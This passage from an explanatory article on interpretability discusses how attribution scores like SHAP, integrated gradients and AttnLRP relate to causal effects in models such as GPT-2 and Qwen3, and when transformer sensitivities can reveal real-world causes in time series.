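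Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the original token and 0.1 with any other. If the original token has a probability of 0.5 given the rest of the prompt, the response's average probability is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$, and the score is $\ln(0.8/0.45) \approx 0.58$. If the original token has a probability of 0.99 instead, the average is 0.793 and the score is about 0.01.

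Replacing the token has the same effect in both cases, but its score is lower in the second because the token can be inferred from the rest of the prompt. A token can therefore have a large causal effect even if its score is near zero.

### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Attribution methods can highlight the same tokens or features because they share an assumption, so their agreement doesn't show that those tokens or features are the real causes. SHAP, a widely used method, gives each input its average effect over all the orders of adding the inputs to a baseline. In the small network, SHAP, integrated gradients and secant slopes all give each input 0.5, yet the effect of changing one input is either 0 or 1.

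Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested how closely three attribution methods agreed when scoring learned features in GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few of its 32,768 features. They trained a small neural classifier, called a probe, on 116 of these features to predict whether a movie review was positive. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times difference from a baseline. The rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

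To measure causal effects, they increased one feature at a time at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". These are the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects:

| Method | Size of effect | Size and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times difference | 0.197 | −0.031 |

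Only the correlations of 0.279 and 0.278 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, and they couldn't predict whether a feature would push GPT-2 toward "wonderful" or "awful".

The scores explain the probe's prediction, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output, and the probe and GPT-2 could use the same features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch because people want to learn about the language model, not the probe. But the low correlations combine attribution errors with differences between the probe and GPT-2, so they don't show that the methods explained the probe badly.

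They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP gave a feature whose activation had changed a higher rank than a randomly chosen other feature 79.2% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, this fell to 52.0%, barely better than chance, so failing to find a responsible feature after a deletion is poor evidence that none exists. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly.

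### Explaining failures on real benchmarks

Most of these tests use short texts or simple classification. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to explain why Qwen3 models failed on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model back toward a correct answer. They then used AttnLRP to attribute the logit difference between the two to the input tokens, and built attribution graphs for cases that the token scores didn't explain.

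Only a minority of the failures were suitable:

| Benchmark | Task | Usable failures |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 17.0% |
| MATH | Math problems | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 19.6% |

On three of the benchmarks, the most common obstacle was that no single replacement token would correct the answer. On EvalPlus, the researchers more often couldn't identify the first wrong token. The results therefore describe failures that depend on a single token, and may not apply to those that build up over many steps.

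On every benchmark except MATH, a human judge could see a cause for most of the usable failures from token scores alone. Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the model had written that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 and continued with the digit 0 instead of 1, a calculation mistake that highlighting words in the prompt can't explain.

The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. When told not to use commas, Qwen3-0.6B used one anyway, and the word "commas" had no negative relevance for that choice. In Qwen3-4B, the same word had clearly negative relevance for the comma. The diagnosis is plausible, but when a model ignores an instruction, we already know that the instruction had too little effect. The scores are more informative when they reveal something unexpected, such as an irrelevant piece of code that pushed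 the model toward a wrong variable.

The diagnoses also depended on human judgment. Two annotators judged whether each failure was explained. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed in only 47–71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterward, they agreed in 88% of the EvalPlus cases they labeled.

Tan and colleagues checked the scores on 60 failures by masking the highest-scored tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token:

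| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the scores identify tokens that matter, and it could help someone decide which part of a prompt to rewrite. But a model can move away from one wrong token and still not reach the right answer, and masking can disrupt a model in other ways. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the success was due to the scores.

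### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Even a perfect result on these tests would show only what caused the model's output. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) studies a model that predicts dementia from a person's words. The study masks the words with high scores, measures how far the predicted probability falls, and then restores them. If masking a word lowers the probability, the word helped cause the prediction. But the word didn't cause dementia, and if the two are really associated, the disease more likely changed how the person speaks.

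The same applies to a language model that has learned that "umbrella" often comes before "rain". Replacing "umbrella" in a prompt may make "rain" much less likely, so the word has a causal effect on the model's output, even though umbrellas do not cause rain.

Under some conditions, however, a predictive model's sensitivity can reveal causes in the world. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove this for time series, such as hourly readings from many sensors. Let $X_{i,t}$ be the value of variable $i$ at time $t$, and let $p$ be its true probability distribution given all past values. The influence of variable $j$ from $\ell$ steps earlier is

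$$H^{\ell}_{j,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t} \mid X_{<t})}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right]$$

The theorem states that $H^{\ell}_{j,i}$ is positive exactly when variable $j$ directly causes variable $i$ at that delay. Besides some smoothness conditions, it requires four assumptions:

- Hidden variables don't create a dependence between a variable and something that isn't its cause.
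- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The model sees far enough back to include every direct cause.
- Causal effects don't cancel so exactly that they leave no trace in the data.

Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and later brings rain. If pressure is a hidden variable, so that the data contain only the reading and the rain, a good model will use the reading to predict rain, and $H$ will be positive even though the barometer doesn't cause rain. If the data also include the pressure, the reading adds no information, and a model that has learned the true distribution won't use it.

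The theorem is about the true distribution, so it would apply equally to any other model that learned this distribution well. Transformers are attractive because they can learn complicated distributions from large amounts of data. The researchers trained a transformer to forecast, averaged the absolute LRP relevance over many examples, and treated the highest-scoring inputs as causes. On simulated data with known causes, this generally matched or outperformed standard methods for finding causal structure, especially with many variables, long delays or changing conditions.

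The method did worse as the number of hidden variables grew, because the transformer learned false links. Passing its results to an algorithm designed for hidden variables removed many of these errors. The user also has to decide how many causes to keep for each variable, so the ranking alone doesn't show which links are real.

Ordinary text doesn't come close to meeting the first assumption. A writer who knows it is raining may mention umbrellas first and rain later, so the writer's knowledge is a hidden cause of both words. Even where the assumptions hold, $H$ is an average over the data, so it can't show that a variable was responsible for a particular event.
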